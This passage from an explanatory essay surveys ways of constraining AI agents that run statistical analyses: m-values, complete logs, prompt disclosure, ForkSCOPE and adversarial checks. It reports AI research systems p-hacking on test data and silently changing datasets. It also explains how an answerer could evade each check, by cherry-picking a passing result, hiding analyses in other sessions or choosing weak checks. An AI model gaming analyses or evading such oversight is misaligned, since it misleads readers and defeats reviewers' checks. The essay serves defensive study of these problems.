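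Miao and colleagues suspect that selective reporting explains this excess, but there may be other explanations. Every result with an m-value below 0.05 was also significant, so the percentages imply that about 34% of the human results were significant, compared with 30% of the agents'. The human teams therefore reported significant results only slightly more often than the agents, but their significant results were more extreme.

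Differences in the standard errors could explain that. An AI agent had checked the agents' specifications and corrected their statistical inference where needed, while the human results stayed as submitted. If some teams underestimated their standard errors, their z-scores would be too large even if they had not selected their results. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

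#### The choice of reference distribution

An m-value can change even if the data and the reported analysis stay the same. Suppose that 100 of the 200 tutoring analyses include the pupil who fell ill, and that the four strongest results all come from the other 100. If the school decides that pupils who fell ill should not count, only those other 100 analyses remain relevant. The upper tail then rises from 4/200 to 4/100, and the m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

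The distribution also depends on the agents' model, personas and instructions, and on the standards of the review. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and say an m-value should be published with the procedure that produced it. When they rebuilt the immigration distribution with Codex, the human results kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but both versions used the same personas and list of choices to vary.

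Before the m-value appeared, Jessica raised a more basic objection on Gelman's blog, in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. She had asked Claude Code to test how robust one of her own papers was, and it varied the statistical model and reported how often the result was significant. She objected that this frequency has no clear meaning, because only one process generated the data and so the specifications are not draws from a probability distribution.

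The m-value partly avoids this objection because Miao and colleagues define the distribution as the results that a stated group of agents produces. A low m-value then means that those agents rarely get such a result, but it doesn't give the probability that the result is wrong.

#### Whether the unusual analysis is the better one

An analysis can be unusual because its author was more careful. In the second round of the DACA study, only a minority of teams defined the eligible group exactly as instructed, and their estimates tended to differ from the majority's. A reference distribution built from all the teams' results would have made these teams look unusual. Del Giudice and Gangestad also pointed out that the best specification may be rare.

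A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask which choice makes the result unusual, and whether that choice would have seemed sensible before anyone knew the result, but it is weak grounds for rejecting the analysis. A high m-value does not guarantee quality either, because the agents may all make the same mistake.

The m-value also does little to restrict an answerer on a contested question. On the immigration question, every z-score in the agents' central 95% range has an m-value of at least 0.05 and so passes the test. That range includes significant effects in both directions, so an answerer could report either. If it knew the reference distribution, it could choose the most favourable result that still passed.

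### Complete logs and disclosed prompts

A reader who sees the whole research process can look for selection directly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. The researchers invented a task about patterns of coloured shapes so that the systems could not rely on anything they had learned in training.

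When deciding what to report, both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the test data, even if they had done badly on the training or validation data. This is a form of p-hacking, because the test data are supposed to be an independent check. The systems also sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such problems. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as a coin toss, when it read only the finished paper, and 74% when it also read the logs and code. The logs and code therefore contain evidence that papers leave out.

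A complete log of one session can still mislead, because it leaves out analyses run in other sessions. An answerer could try 50 analyses in one session, then open a new session and run only the best of them, and the second log would accurately record a single analysis. A user could get the same result by asking the question 20 times and keeping one answer. To prevent this, the company that runs the system would have to keep the logs itself and link all sessions that used the same data. Even then, a user could explore the data with another company's system first.

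Bias is not always obvious from a log, either. If an agent revises its model mainly after unwelcome results, each revision can look reasonable on its own, and a reviewer would have to compare many decisions to notice the pattern.

Disclosing prompts takes less work. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, a request for support changed most of Claude Code's verdicts. Readers could not have inferred that request from the conclusions alone, but they would have seen it in a disclosed prompt.

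Disclosure is effective only if it covers everything the model received. A user can reveal a preference in an earlier conversation, in the description of a dataset or in a file that the agent reads. The company may also have added instructions. And readers may not know how much to discount a conclusion that followed a leading prompt, since models differ in how strongly they respond to one.

### Decisions missing from the written report

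Even an honest report leaves out some analytic decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system, released in September 2026, that finds these decisions in code and checks whether the accompanying report mentions them.

ForkSCOPE uses language models to separate the passages in each script that contain a decision from those that do not. It links each decision to the sentences that describe it. A decision with no matching sentence is called silent. The system then groups equivalent decisions from different scripts into options, and competing options into forks. Two options compete if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

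Balaji and colleagues applied the system to 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by AI agents from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams. It found 3,946 decisions and sorted them into 777 options and 317 forks. Most forks were rare. Only 17 arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially.

Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, or one to two in a typical analysis. The written reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for AI agents and 85% for people. The AI reports were more informative by these measures, but 19 human analyses are too few for a firm comparison.

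The system does not start from a fixed list of decisions. Of the decisions that analysts faced most often, 60% were missing from the list that Bertran and colleagues had prepared for the same data. Honest answers to every question on a standard disclosure form could therefore still leave out common decisions.

Some of ForkSCOPE's figures are uncertain. The share of silent decisions roughly doubled when a different Claude model read the reports, and Balaji and colleagues do not know which reading was more accurate. The number of forks ranged from 281 to 317 when they repeated the last stage on identical input. The common forks were much more stable, and all 40 that appeared in more than ten analyses came out the same when the team rebuilt the whole map. The full analysis cost $804, or about $3.60 per script.

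The system's viewer shows which forks are associated with differences in the conclusion, but not which option leads to which result. Balaji and colleagues left that out so that reviewers would judge each option on its merits instead of looking for options that give the answer they prefer.

An answerer could satisfy ForkSCOPE by describing every decision in its final script, even if it chose each one because of the result. The system compares the final script with the report, so without a log it cannot find analyses that the answerer tried and deleted.

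### Trying to break the result

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should put their effort into disproving a claim. If agents make it easy to produce supporting analyses, they also make it easy to look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn a result.

To show the need for this, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They asked one to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both could use only defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27 (p = 0.0006). The second found no association (p = 0.86).

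The agents' verdicts conflict more than their evidence does, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, in the same units, ran from −0.05 to 0.06 and so includes the first agent's estimate. The first agent's effect is also tiny, so a check for practical importance would have weakened its claim without further modelling.

Fa and Culjak do not test whether requiring attempts at refutation would reduce false findings. A system that chose its own checks could pick ones its result was sure to pass, so the user or a separate system should choose them. Fa and Culjak also stress that reanalysing the same data can rule out only some explanations, and that ruling out others requires a new experiment.

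### What each constraint leaves open

An analyst who evades one constraint may still be limited by another, because the constraints apply to different parts of the analysis. The table also covers AI review, feedback between agents, multiverse reports and the reusable holdout.

| Constraint | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specified design | Which groups to compare | Data preparation, covariates, errors in following the design |
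| Cleaned data supplied by someone else | Exclusions and coding of variables | Covariates and model; the choices of whoever cleaned the data |
| Preregistration | Changes after the plan is on record | Earlier exploration, vague plans, unreported departures |
| Registered Report | The same, plus the reward for a significant result | Earlier exploration of existing data |
| Registration for a future model | Tuning a prompt to one model's weaknesses | Weaknesses that models share; choices about data that already exist |
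| m-value | Results far from those of the reference agents | Any result within their range; the choice of reference |
| Complete log | Concealment of abandoned analyses | Sessions outside the log; biased reasons for revising |
| Prompt disclosure | Hidden requests for a particular answer | Hints outside the prompt; the model's own habits |
| ForkSCOPE | Decisions that the report omits | Deleted analyses; the real reason for each choice |
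| Attempts to break the result | Claims that fail an obvious check | Weak checks; explanations that only new data can test |
| AI review | Serious errors of method | Selection among acceptable analyses |
| Feedback between agents | Some differences between their results | Imitation and shared mistakes |
| Multiverse report | Presenting one favourable result alone | Which options to list |
| Reusable holdout | Patterns that exist only in the sample | Which quantity to estimate |
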